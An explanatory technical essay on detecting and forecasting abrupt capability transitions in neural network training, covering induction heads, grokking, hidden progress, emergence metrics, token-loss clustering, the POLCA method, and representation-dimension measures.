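# Forecasting capability transitions in training that no one has specified in advance

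## Why forecasts of a transition usually start from a named skill

A capability transition is a change, over a short part of training, in what a neural network can do or in the internal structure behind that ability. For example, a language model may begin to copy repeated phrases, or a small network that had memorised sums may begin to add. Researchers usually try to predict such a change by picking a skill and then looking for a measurable sign that it is coming, which doesn't help with skills nobody has thought of. It is harder to predict a transition without knowing what will change. Much of the interest in doing so comes from safety, since dangerous behaviour might also arrive abruptly, as Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic warned in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

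### Steps, checkpoints and loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which start out random. In each training step, an algorithm runs the network on a batch of examples, computes how wrong the outputs were, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Training repeats this step many thousands of times. Engineers periodically save a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint. Most of what researchers know about transitions comes from comparing checkpoints.

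A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). It gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the per-token loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and a probability of one hundredth gives 4.6. The loss that people plot during training is the average over many tokens, and it mostly falls smoothly.

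Averaging accounts for part of that smoothness. Suppose a new skill matters for one token in ten thousand and cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 nats to 1. The average falls by 0.0004 nats, too little to notice on the curve. The losses of single tokens are much less smooth. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes work by Chang and colleagues on a million held-out tokens in five training runs. In that work, the loss on individual tokens sometimes jumped or dropped suddenly, at points that recurred from run to run.

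### Induction heads

The formation of induction heads is one of the best-studied transitions in language models. An attention head is a component of a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) that lets the model use information from earlier tokens when it processes the current one. An induction head is an attention head that completes repeated patterns. If the text contains A B and later A again, the head raises the probability of B. It does this for any A and B, so it can continue a sequence that never occurred in the training data.

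The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head writes into each position which token came just before it, so the position of B carries the information "preceded by A". In the later layer, at the second A, the induction head attends to the position with that information and raises the predicted probability of B. An ordinary one-layer transformer cannot do this, because its attention scores depend only on the attending token and the token it attends to, and B alone carries no information about what came before it. The previous-token head is therefore an obvious precursor to watch for anyone who knows the mechanism.

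Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how well a model used its context by subtracting its loss on the 500th token of a text from its loss on the 50th. Early in training the difference was under 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens it rose to about 0.4 nats, which means that the model gave the correct 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gave the correct 50th. The difference then stayed at about that value, which was similar for models of very different sizes. Induction heads appeared in the same window, as did a bump in the average loss, the only part of the curve that was not convex. A change must affect a great many tokens to be visible in the average loss. For the large models, the transition took perhaps 1–2% of training.

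The losses on individual tokens fit this explanation. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the loss on the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times, fell sharply during the window. The loss on "Potter" after "Mrs" rose, because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" both times it appeared earlier.

Co-occurrence is weak evidence of cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the models. They changed the architecture so that a head could match directly on the preceding token without relying on another layer. One-layer models, which had never gone through the transition, now did, and deeper models went through it earlier. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. For the largest models, the evidence is still correlational.

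All of this depends on knowing what to look for. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads with a prefix-matching score. They fed the model a random sequence twice and measured how much each head attended to the token that had followed the current one in the first copy. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) uses a similar quantity, "induction strength", which is the attention a head pays to the correct label in the context minus the attention it pays to the wrong one. Both are good measurements of induction, but someone who had never heard of induction would have had no reason to compute them.

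### A progress measure read off the finished circuit

A progress measure is a quantity that changes gradually while the headline behaviour still looks stuck, and that gives some indication of when the behaviour will change. The clearest example comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got those right, but it did very poorly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs), accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to near 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump from memorising to generalising *grokking*.

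Nanda and colleagues took the finished network apart to see how it added. It turns each number into an angle. For a frequency $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, the network represents the input $a$ by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, does the same for $b$, and combines them with the school identity

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

and its counterpart for the sine, with $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$. Each possible answer $c$ then receives a score built from terms $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, one per frequency. When $c$ is the right answer, every term reaches its maximum of 1. For a wrong answer the waves are out of step and largely cancel. This network used five frequencies, $k = 14, 35, 41, 42$ and $52$.

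Two measures track the circuit's progress. Restricted loss is the network's loss when one keeps only the parts of its output at those five frequencies, so it shows how well the addition circuit would work alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when one deletes those parts instead, so it rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit rather than on memory. Up to epoch 1,400 the network memorised. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400 the ordinary training and test losses barely moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, which shows that the circuit was forming during those roughly 8,000 epochs. The test loss collapsed only afterwards, when weight decay (a steady pull of all parameters towards zero) removed the memorised answers.

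Both measures use five frequencies taken from the trained network, so nobody could have written the formula down at epoch 1,400 and had 8,000 epochs of warning. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are specific to small networks on one algorithmic task, and that they have no general notion of criticality that would predict when the change will come.

They also tracked two quantities that require less prior knowledge. One was the sparsity of the weights in the Fourier basis, meaning how far the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, whichever those are. It rose sharply only in the last phase, when the transition was already under way, so in this case the measure that required less knowledge also gave less warning. Using it still requires knowing which basis to look in, and that knowledge does not carry over to a related task. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines networks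 that learned to multiply modulo a prime. Their weights look dense and patternless in the Fourier basis that suits addition, and the sparse structure appears only under a different transform that suits multiplication. A researcher watching for sparsity in the first basis would have missed it.

The other quantity was the sum of the squared weights, which anyone can plot for any network during training. It fell smoothly as the circuit formed and more steeply afterwards. Nanda and colleagues used it to connect the phases to weight decay. It would be a poor warning sign on its own, since weight decay pushes it down whether or not a general solution is forming.

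### Progress while the loss is flat

A flat loss could mean that the network is searching at random until it finds the answer, in which case no signal would precede the transition. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested this possibility on a problem where random search seems plausible. The input is a string of $n$ signs, each +1 or −1. The label is the product of $k$ of them, and the network has to discover which $k$. For $n=50$ and $k=3$ there are 19,600 candidate subsets. A guess that gets two of the three positions right is uncorrelated with the label, so it scores no better than a guess that gets none right.

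For most architectures, error stays near chance for a long time and then falls rapidly. Yet the runs do not behave like random search, which would sometimes succeed early. In a million trials, none did. Runs that started from the same weights but used different data finished at similar times, so the starting weights largely determined when a run finished.

An idealised network that Barak and colleagues could analyse exactly shows why. It splits the input into $k$ blocks with one relevant position in each, and multiplies together one weighted sum per block. The gradient on each relevant weight is then the product of the other $k-1$ relevant weights. If all of them start at 1 they grow together, according to

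$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^{k-1},$$

while the irrelevant weights stay put. For $k=3$ the solution is $w = 1/(1-t)$. The weight doubles by half-time and reaches 10 at nine tenths of the time. In a block of 100 inputs, the irrelevant weights together contribute noise of about size 10, so for roughly 90% of the run the relevant weight is growing and the output still looks like guesswork. Barak and colleagues prove the general form. For $k \ge 3$, the share of time this network spends with an error of 49% or more is at least $1 - O((n/k)^{1-k/2})$, which approaches the whole run as the input gets longer.

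In ordinary networks, the hidden growth showed up in the weight-movement norm, $\lVert w_t - w_0 \rVert_\infty$, which is the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. The norm rose while the loss stayed flat, and it behaved differently when the network trained on noise instead of a real parity. Its formula doesn't include parity or the hidden subset, so a measure can track progress towards a skill without specifying the skill, at least where the network has only one thing to learn. A language model's weights change throughout training for thousands of reasons at once, and it is far from obvious that such a crude measure would still be informative.

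### The metric objection

Some abrupt gains may result from how a task is scored. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues this in response to reports that large models suddenly acquire abilities that smaller ones lack. Suppose a task requires $L$ consecutive correct tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently. An exact-match score is then $p^L$, while the expected number of wrong tokens is $L(1-p)$. With five tokens, as $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, expected errors fall evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, while exact match rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Only the exact-match scores look like a breakthrough, though both measures describe the same model. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics.

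Schaeffer and colleagues compared models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints from a single training run. A sudden rise in an exact-match score between two checkpoints is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model.

Discontinuous metrics do not explain every transition. The induction transition and grokking both appear in the loss, which is continuous. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, replacing accuracy with the probability of the right answer and the Brier score (a squared error on probabilities). Performance still began to improve only once the training loss had fallen below a certain value. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaced exact match on addition problems with the largest loss on any token of the answer,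 and networks that differed only in their random seed still fell into separate clusters. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not count as a jump under the threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues used.

Even if smooth metrics remove most apparent jumps, they help forecast only the skills that someone has already thought to test. A smooth metric for addition, for example, still needs a list of sums with their answers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in an explainer that researchers devised the smooth metrics only after the jumps had been discovered, and that nobody can predict a capability they did not think to measure. It also notes that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter in practice, since a model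 that can almost do a task may be little more useful than one that cannot do it at all.

### Where knowledge of the skill gets in

A signal is task-agnostic if its formula doesn't refer to any skill or mechanism. The weight-movement norm meets this definition, but restricted loss doesn't. Researchers can still use knowledge of the skill when they choose a task-agnostic signal's inputs and the event they check it against.

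Researchers compute a signal at every checkpoint on a fixed collection of inputs, called a probe set, and the choice of inputs can tie the signal to a particular skill even when the formula is general. For example, average loss becomes a test for induction when it is computed on random tokens repeated twice. Only copying can predict the second half of such a text, so the loss there stays at chance level until the model can copy and then drops. Broad samples of ordinary text favour particular skills less strongly, but they also miss abilities that none of their tokens exercise.

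A forecasting method can also depend on a named skill through the event used to validate it, which is easier to overlook. Olsson and colleagues collected each checkpoint's losses on 10,000 randomly chosen tokens. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to plot each model's path through training on a plane. The paths turn sharply during the induction window. Neither the formula nor the choice of tokens refers to induction, but a path has many bends, and they looked at this one because the in-context learning score had already shown when the transition happened. A researcher who knows when a transition happened can choose the smoothing, threshold and bend that match it, often without meaning to.

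Some knowledge of the event is unavoidable at this stage, because an alarm can only be scored against a known event. The important questions are whether the researcher fixed the method before looking at the results and whether the method avoids false alarms. Answering the second question requires negative runs, in which the capability never appears. The examples above include several: one-layer transformers never form induction heads (and their paths do not turn), networks without weight decay or some other regularisation do not grok modular addition, and a network trained on noise has no parity to learn.

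### Detection, nowcast and forecast

Claims of early warning also conflate three results that differ in timing. Retrospective detection locates a transition using data from after it happened. A nowcast is an alarm raised during the transition. A forecast is an alarm raised before the transition, using only what was available at that moment. Its lead time is the number of training steps between the alarm and the transition.

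A signal that changes before a transition can't be used to forecast it if computing the signal requires data from later in training. Restricted loss starts to fall thousands of epochs before grokking, but calculating it requires the finished network, so it detects the precursor only in retrospect. Other analyses commonly use later data in less obvious ways. Principal component analysis over all the checkpoints of a run sets its axes partly from the late ones, so the position of an early checkpoint on the plane depends on training that had not yet happened. Smoothing a curve with a window centred on each point also uses later data, though only from within the window.

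Whether an alarm counts as a forecast also depends on how we date the transition. If the induction window opens at 2.5 billion tokens and closes at 5 billion, an alarm at 3 billion is a nowcast because the window is already open. But if we date the transition by its midpoint, 3.75 billion, the same alarm is a forecast made 750 million tokens ahead.

Both distinctions, where a method uses knowledge of the skill and when it could first have triggered an alarm, apply to every candidate signal, from clusters of token losses to features inside the network. Success on one doesn't imply success on the other. Prefix matching can be computed at any checkpoint during training, but it is useless for an unknown skill. The weight-movement norm can also be computed during training and requires no knowledge of the skill, but a steadily rising curve gives no date unless someone sets a threshold before the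 run.

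## Grouping tokens whose loss falls together

Researchers can plot a loss curve without naming a skill in advance, but the usual curve averages over so many tokens that it hides most transitions. One remedy is to record the loss on each token in the probe set separately. Loss should fall at about the same time on tokens that depend on the same new skill, so a researcher could group tokens by when their loss falls and then work out what they have in common. This can give warning only if the group becomes visible early enough and if loss on tokens that share a skill does fall together.

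### How a transition disappears from the average

A large drop in loss on a few tokens hardly changes the average. For instance, a drop of 2 nats on 0.1% of tokens lowers the mean by only 0.002 nats. The measured drop would be a thousand times larger if the average covered only those tokens, but nobody knows in advance which tokens they are.

Transitions also blur together because they happen throughout training. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens and followed the losses of individual validation tokens. They fitted each token's history with an S-shaped curve,

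$$\ell_i(t) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\,[1-\sigma(\lambda_i(t-\tau_i))],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\Delta_i$ is the size of the drop, $\lambda_i$ its sharpness and $\tau_i$ the step at its centre, which they call the learning time. After they lined the curves up by learning time, drops from early and late in training had nearly the same average shape. The slope of the mean loss at any moment therefore depends mostly on how many tokens are at their learning time. Many tokens have early learning times and progressively fewer have late ones, so the mean falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly, without visible steps.

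Fitting a one-step curve gives one learning time even for a token that improved in several stages, so the fits don't prove that every token has a single transition. Wang and colleagues present the curve as a way to extract the main drop from noisy data, not as an exact description.

### Skills as discrete units

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a theory of why many small transitions might add up to a smooth curve. They assume that prediction breaks down into discrete skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a network has either learned a given quantum or not. They also assume that networks first learn the quanta that help on the most tokens, and that the frequency with which the $k$-th quantum is useful follows a power law, $p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$.

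The smooth curve follows in a few lines. Suppose each token depends on one quantum, and that learning the quantum lowers the loss on its tokens from $b$ to $a$. A network that has learned the first $n$ quanta still pays the extra $b-a$ on all tokens that need a later one, so its mean loss is

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha},$$

where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is a constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1. Every skill arrives in a jump, yet the mean loss declines as a power of the number of skills.

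Michaud and colleagues built a data set where the assumptions hold by construction. It contains 500 versions of the parity problem that Barak and colleagues studied. Each version has its own hidden set of three positions among 100 bits, and a separate label in the input identifies the version. The versions appear with power-law frequencies, with $\alpha = 0.4$. During training, the loss on each version stayed on a plateau and then dropped, at different times for different versions, while the overall loss fell smoothly. Most versions are so rare that solving one barely changes the overall loss. The hundredth most common version, for example, accounts for about 0.05% of the examples. Reducing the loss on those examples from 0.69 nats, the value for a coin flip, to zero lowers the overall loss by less than 0.0004 nats.

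Michaud and colleagues suggest that when training uses each example once, the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency. If so, with $\alpha = 0.4$, the hundredth quantum should take about $100^{1.4} \approx 630$ times as long to learn as the first. They remark that one could forecast a future capability by estimating how often it would help prediction in the training corpus, but someone has to say what the skill is before estimating that frequency. For skills no one has named, a developer could use the theory to estimate roughly how many to expect, but not what they would be. With the same $\alpha$, doubling the number of training steps multiplies the number of learned skills by about 1.6.

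It is less clear that language models work this way. Michaud and colleagues compared the losses of about ten million tokens across Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. The loss fell abruptly at one model size on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes. Borrowing terms from genetics, they call a token monogenic if predicting it depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on several. Every example in their toy problem is monogenic, whereas most natural tokens appear to be polygenic.

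Calling a token "polygenic" may assume too much, however. Its loss might fall gradually because it depends on many discrete skills, or because there are no discrete skills to find, and we can't tell which from the loss curve alone. Michaud and colleagues say that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption, and acknowledge that a smooth process could be the simpler explanation. The apparently monogenic tokens are uncertain too, because with only one training run per model size, a sharp drop could be noise. The theory also treats skills as independent, though some presumably build on others.

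### Clustering tokens by their gradients

If quanta exist, tokens that use the same quantum should rely on the same part of the network. Michaud and colleagues looked for this overlap in the gradients. The gradient of a token's loss is a list with one number per parameter, and each number is how fast the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Two tokens that rely on the same part of the network should have large entries for the same parameters.

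They took 10,000 tokens and computed each one's gradient in the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters, not counting its token embeddings. They rescaled the gradients to length 1, so that only direction mattered, and measured the angle between every pair. They then sorted the tokens into 400 clusters using spectral clustering, a standard algorithm that groups items by their pairwise similarities.

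Many, but not all, of the clusters made sense. Most consisted of cases where the model predicted the same token, usually for a coherent reason. Others were more abstract, such as one where the model continued numerical sequences and the predicted numbers varied. To test the theory, Michaud and colleagues plotted cluster size against rank. The model-size results implied a slope of about −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of 0.2 or more, which is compatible with the theory but also with many alternatives.

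The formula doesn't refer to any particular skill, so the method is task-agnostic. However, Michaud and colleagues used only tokens that the model already predicted correctly with a loss below 0.1 nats, which is a more important limitation here than the rough slope. The clusters therefore show skills the network already has and would not include one it is about to acquire. The method also assigns each token to one cluster, which is awkward if most tokens are polygenic.

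### Splitting a loss change by direction

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, deal with polygenic tokens by splitting up each token's loss before clustering. Their method, POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation), divides the parameter movement in each training step into components along different directions and works out how much each component changed the loss on a given token. If a skill corresponds to movement along one direction, the loss change due to that direction should speed up when the network acquires the skill, for every token that needs it.

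**Choosing the directions.** Kangaslahti and colleagues use directions in which the loss surface curves most sharply. These are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. At each of a series of checkpoints, they remove from the Hessian everything along the directions already collected, then add the top eigenvector of what is left to the collection. Fifty checkpoints give fifty mutually perpendicular directions. The full Hessian of their 9-million-parameter model would have about 90 trillion entries, so they use an algorithm that needs only the product of the Hessian with a vector.

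**Attributing the loss change.** The next step adapts loss change allocation, a method by Lan and colleagues that divides a change in the loss among single parameters. POLCA divides it among the chosen directions instead, and does so for each token $x$ separately. Let $g_t(x)$ be the gradient of the token's loss at checkpoint $t$, and let $\delta_t$ be the movement of the parameters from that checkpoint to the next. The part of the loss change due to direction $b$, a vector of length 1, is then, to first order,

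$$(b\cdot g_t(x))\,(b\cdot\delta_t).$$

The left factor is the slope of the token's loss along $b$, and the right factor is how far the parameters moved along $b$. If the slope is 0.5 nats per unit and the parameters moved by −0.2 units, the movement lowered the token's loss by 0.1 nats. The movement is the same for all tokens, so two tokens get similar histories along $b$ if their slopes along $b$ stay similar. POLCA is therefore similar to gradient clustering, but it also takes into account how the gradients change over time.

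**Correcting for curvature.** The formula treats the loss as linear, but Kangaslahti and colleagues chose their directions because the loss surface curves along them. They therefore add a second-order term, $\tfrac12\lambda_t(x,b)\,(b\cdot\delta_t)^2$, where $\lambda_t(x,b)$ is the curvature of the token's loss along $b$. Computing this curvature for every token would take too much compute, so they estimate it from the curvature of the average loss, scaled by how much the token's gradient along $b$ changed relative to the average gradient.

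**Adding up and clustering.** Summing these contributions from the start of training gives the projected loss,

$$L_b(x,\theta_t)=\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\text{POLCA}(x,b;\theta_i).$$

If a token's projected loss along $b$ is −1, movement along $b$ has so far lowered the loss on that token by about 1 nat. Kangaslahti and colleagues discard directions along which the mean projected loss rises over the run, because these mostly reflect the parameters bouncing back and forth. For each remaining direction, they also discard the tokens whose projected loss rises. They then cluster the remaining projected-loss curves with HDBSCAN, which finds densely packed groups and leaves isolated curves unassigned. They cluster each direction separately, so one token can belong to several groups.

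**Identifying hidden breakthroughs.** The last step dates the sudden change in each curve $f$. The date is the step $t$ at which

$$[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]$$

is largest, in other words where the slope increases most between one interval of length $\Delta$ and the next. A group has a hidden breakthrough if the average of its dates comes after a step $\tau$ beyond which the ordinary loss curve is flat.

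This definition sets no minimum size for a breakthrough. Every curve has a point where its slope increases most, so even a curve that contains only noise has a breakthrough. The formula is meant to mark the start of a breakthrough, but taken literally, it marks the end when the loss is falling. For the sequence 5, 5, 3, 1, 1 with $\Delta = 1$, the expression is −2 where the drop begins and +2 where it levels off.

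### Carried digits and Wikipedia text

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried the method on a problem with known skills. They trained a three-layer transformer with about 9 million parameters to add pairs of three-digit numbers, and followed 5,000 output digits from 1,250 sums. One kind of skill is getting the digit in a given position right. Another is carrying. In 247 + 138, for example, the units add up to 15, so the tens digit is 4 + 3 + 1.

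Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions fairly well, because the network learned them at different times, but it did not isolate carrying. Carries made up 51.4% of the cluster richest in them. This was hardly better than no sorting, since about 47% of all tens and hundreds digits involve a carry if the numbers are drawn uniformly. With POLCA, the highest share was 97.3%, and that cluster contained 74% of the relevant carry tokens, excluding those that HDBSCAN had not assigned to a cluster.

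Kangaslahti and colleagues ran the same test on several variants. With $\Delta = 100$, they counted a breakthrough as hidden if it came after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off.

| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Share of clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.514 | 0 |
| Squared gradient along the Hessian directions | 0.664 | 0.284 |
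| Loss change by single parameter | 0.792 | 0.019 |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 0.031 |
| POLCA without the second-order term | 0.948 | 0.307 |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.355 |

Random directions already gave a share of 0.902, so most of the gain on carrying comes from splitting up the loss at all, and only a little comes from the Hessian. The late breakthroughs depend much more on the choice of directions. They almost vanish with random directions, but they are nearly as common with squared gradients as with the Hessian, even though squared gradients separate carries badly. A high share of hidden breakthroughs doesn't mean that the clusters correspond to skills. The second-order term changed little, although it takes a lot of extra work.

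Part of POLCA's lead over the ordinary loss may come from having more attempts, since the table compares the best cluster from up to fifty directions with the best from a single clustering. That can't be the whole explanation, because the single-parameter version also had fifty attempts and reached only 0.792. A more serious concern is that Kangaslahti and colleagues used known skills to help select the method, even though its formula doesn't include any. They chose the clustering settings to work well on the arithmetic problem, and preferred Hessian directions to several alternatives for the same reason.

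The second experiment is a fairer test in this respect, because it used similar settings on text with no list of skills. The model was a three-layer transformer with 40 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, and the probe set had 12,600 tokens. Of 30 directions, 26 passed the check for rising loss. To label a cluster, Kangaslahti and colleagues tagged each token and the three before it by part of speech. A label counted as simple if one or two tags at some position covered at least 70% of the cluster. Of the 26 directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. One cluster consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. One direction separated noun phrases that rename the preceding noun from similar phrases in lists, and one group's projected loss rose while the other's fell. Clusters of ordinary loss curves showed sudden drops only very early in training.

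The groups were easy to describe for 22 of the 26 directions, but this doesn't show that each group went through a sudden change. It is also hard to judge how impressive that count is without the same count for groups formed in a cruder way, such as by the predicted word alone. Part-of-speech tags miss any skill that isn't grammatical, so the other four directions may have contained such skills.

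Neither experiment could find small groups. The smallest permitted cluster had 150 tokens in the arithmetic run and 300 in the Wikipedia run, or 3% and 2.4% of the probe set. The transition from the start of this section, which affected 0.1% of tokens, would have involved about a dozen Wikipedia tokens, and HDBSCAN would have left them unassigned. A larger probe set would not be enough to fix this, because another HDBSCAN setting, the number of close neighbours a curve needs to count as part of a dense region, grew in proportion to the number of tokens.

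If the directions covered all of the movement, the projected losses would add up to the ordinary loss, apart from approximation error. So if a hidden breakthrough takes 1 nat off a token's loss along one direction while its ordinary loss stays flat, movement along other directions must be adding about 1 nat back. The network may well be changing internally, but its predictions for that token aren't improving yet. Such a change could be a useful precursor if the offsetting movement later stops and the improvement becomes visible. Kangaslahti and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

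### What an online version would need

As published, POLCA detects breakthroughs retrospectively. It can use a direction from a later checkpoint to reveal an earlier drop in loss. Its filters for directions and tokens compare the beginning of the run with its end, HDBSCAN groups complete curves, and the date of a breakthrough is a maximum over the whole run. Setting the threshold $\tau$ also requires knowing where the loss eventually flattened.

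The procedure for finding directions works through the checkpoints in order, and the projected loss at step $t$ is a sum over earlier steps, so both could be computed during training from the checkpoints saved so far. An online version would have to repeat the filtering and clustering as new checkpoints arrived, and match each new set of clusters to the previous one to follow each group over time. It would also need an alarm rule fixed before the run, with a minimum size for the change, and negative runs to measure how often the rule gives false alarms. The resources required would be an obstacle in large models. Kangaslahti and colleagues name the Hessian and the frequent checkpoints as the main difficulties, although the good results without the second-order term suggest that the computation could be reduced.

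No one appears to have published such a version. If built, it would most naturally be a nowcast, because POLCA measures pieces of the loss change as they occur. With $\Delta = 100$, the published formula also cannot date anything until 100 steps later. A forecast would require showing that a group forms, or starts to move along some direction, well before the model's predictions change.

Wang and colleagues came closest to forecasting with learning times, by transferring them from one run to another. They trained a reference model, estimated learning times for a billion tokens, and ranked text samples by how many of their tokens had learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. When they resumed training at step 2,000 with more of the high-ranking samples, the validation loss fell 11% faster. The reference run therefore contained information about what the network was ready to learn next,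 and they could use it without naming any skills.

They examined this further on synthetic arithmetic. Two models trained on different mixtures of easy and hard problems learned the same examples in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.87, though the order was less reliable for examples learned late. They also resumed training from three points in a run, giving extra weight to examples from one part of the reference timetable at a time. The extra weight helped when the examples were due at around that point in training, but did little or nothing for examples due much later. In this setting, an example becomes easier to learn some time before its scheduled transition, and a precursor would have to detect that kind of change.

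But such a timetable covers only what the reference model learned, so it omits any ability that only a larger model acquires. Those are the transitions for which a warning would matter most. Wang and colleagues also tried extrapolating each sample's loss curve with a power law, and again sped up training by about 12%. Because a power law is smooth, this method predicts which samples will improve most but doesn't predict any jump.

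Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, come closer to forecasting a jump by grouping questions instead of tokens. They studied 56 language models of different sizes on benchmarks where accuracy stays flat and then rises sharply as models grow. Using only the models below the jump, they sorted the questions by difficulty and found that two opposing trends combined to produce the flat stretch. As models grew, performance on easy questions improved and then worsened, while performance on hard questions worsened and then improved. Wu and Lo fitted a curve to each group, extended both curves and averaged them. On three benchmarks, the averaged curve captured the rise.

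Wu and Lo's test isn't a forecast of an unspecified transition, because every question comes from a named benchmark with an answer key. They also located the jump by eye on the full accuracy curve and cut off their data just before it. Someone forecasting in real time would not know where to cut, and the test doesn't show whether the same procedure, applied earlier, would have predicted a jump that never came.

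### When one skill arrives at different times

Kangaslahti and colleagues assume that examples whose losses change at similar times along the same direction probably rely on the same skill. Clustering can group all the examples that rely on one skill only if their losses also change at similar times. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that these losses often change at different times.

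Baherwani and colleagues used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each using a different random seed. They gave a model a single prompt, for example a string followed by all but the last token of the same string, and looked for the first checkpoint at which the correct continuation was the most likely one. On this copying task, that checkpoint varied widely between runs of the same size. Some of the smaller models never succeeded, while larger ones succeeded earlier on average. This fits poorly with the examples that Wang and colleagues show, in which the same token improved at similar times in three runs. The two studies may concern different tokens, since Baherwani and colleagues chose a few tasks that small models find difficult, while Wang and colleagues show representative cases from much broader text.

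Within a single run, the model also succeeded on different prompts for the same task at different steps, so Baherwani and colleagues based their main analysis on one prompt at a time. They then asked whether the model used the same mechanism across prompts. For each prompt, they took the checkpoint just before the model succeeded and replaced one head's attention pattern with its pattern from the checkpoint just after. They repeated this for every head and kept the 16 whose replacement raised the probability of the correct token most.

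In seven runs of the 410-million-parameter model, the lists for two copying prompts shared on average 6 of the 26 heads that appeared on either list, an overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.05 for lists drawn at random. The overlap ranged from 0.07 to 0.46 across runs. The prompts therefore seem to share part of a mechanism, in some runs a small part, even though the model begins to handle them at different times. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that one circuit does the copying while others determine when to apply it, and that the network may learn when to apply it at different rates for different prompts.

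Clustering by timing can therefore make one skill look like several. Suppose copying affects 3% of a probe set but arrives in three waves of 1% each. Every wave would fall below the minimum cluster size in the experiments above, so the skill would be missing from the results even though the probe set covers it well. If the waves were large enough to form clusters, a researcher would count three transitions instead of one. The evidence comes from simple tasks and small models, and Kangaslahti and colleagues recovered most of the carries in a single cluster, so the problem may be worse for some skills than for others. POLCA's directions don't remove this problem, because POLCA still groups the curves along each direction by when they move.

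Uneven timing could also be useful. If the loss on a skill's first examples drops long before the loss on the rest, an alarm based on those first examples could give early warning. A researcher would have to know which of the unsolved examples belong to the same group. They can't tell from timing, because the loss on those examples hasn't dropped yet. But the losses might already fluctuate together, which is the idea behind the covariance signals discussed later. Gradients might also help identify the group, but Michaud and colleagues clustered only tokens that the model already predicted well. It is an open question whether the gradients of tokens that a network still gets wrong are grouped by the skill it will eventually use for them.

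## Changes in the effective dimension of representations

The loss on a token changes only when the model's predictions change, so even a well-chosen group of loss curves may give no advance warning of a transition. The network's internal state could change earlier. Each layer of a transformer turns every input token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called a representation. During training, these vectors may come to vary along many directions or only a few. The number of directions that account for most of the variation is their effective dimension, which researchers can compute at a checkpoint without choosing a skill to test.

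### Counting directions

RankMe is a common measure of effective dimension. To compute it, one runs the model on a probe set, stacks the representations into a matrix, and finds the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing every singular value by their sum gives shares $p_i$, and RankMe is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

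$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

With four equal singular values, each share is 1/4, the entropy is $\ln 4$, and RankMe is 4. With values of 97, 1, 1 and 1, the entropy is 0.17 and RankMe is 1.18, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

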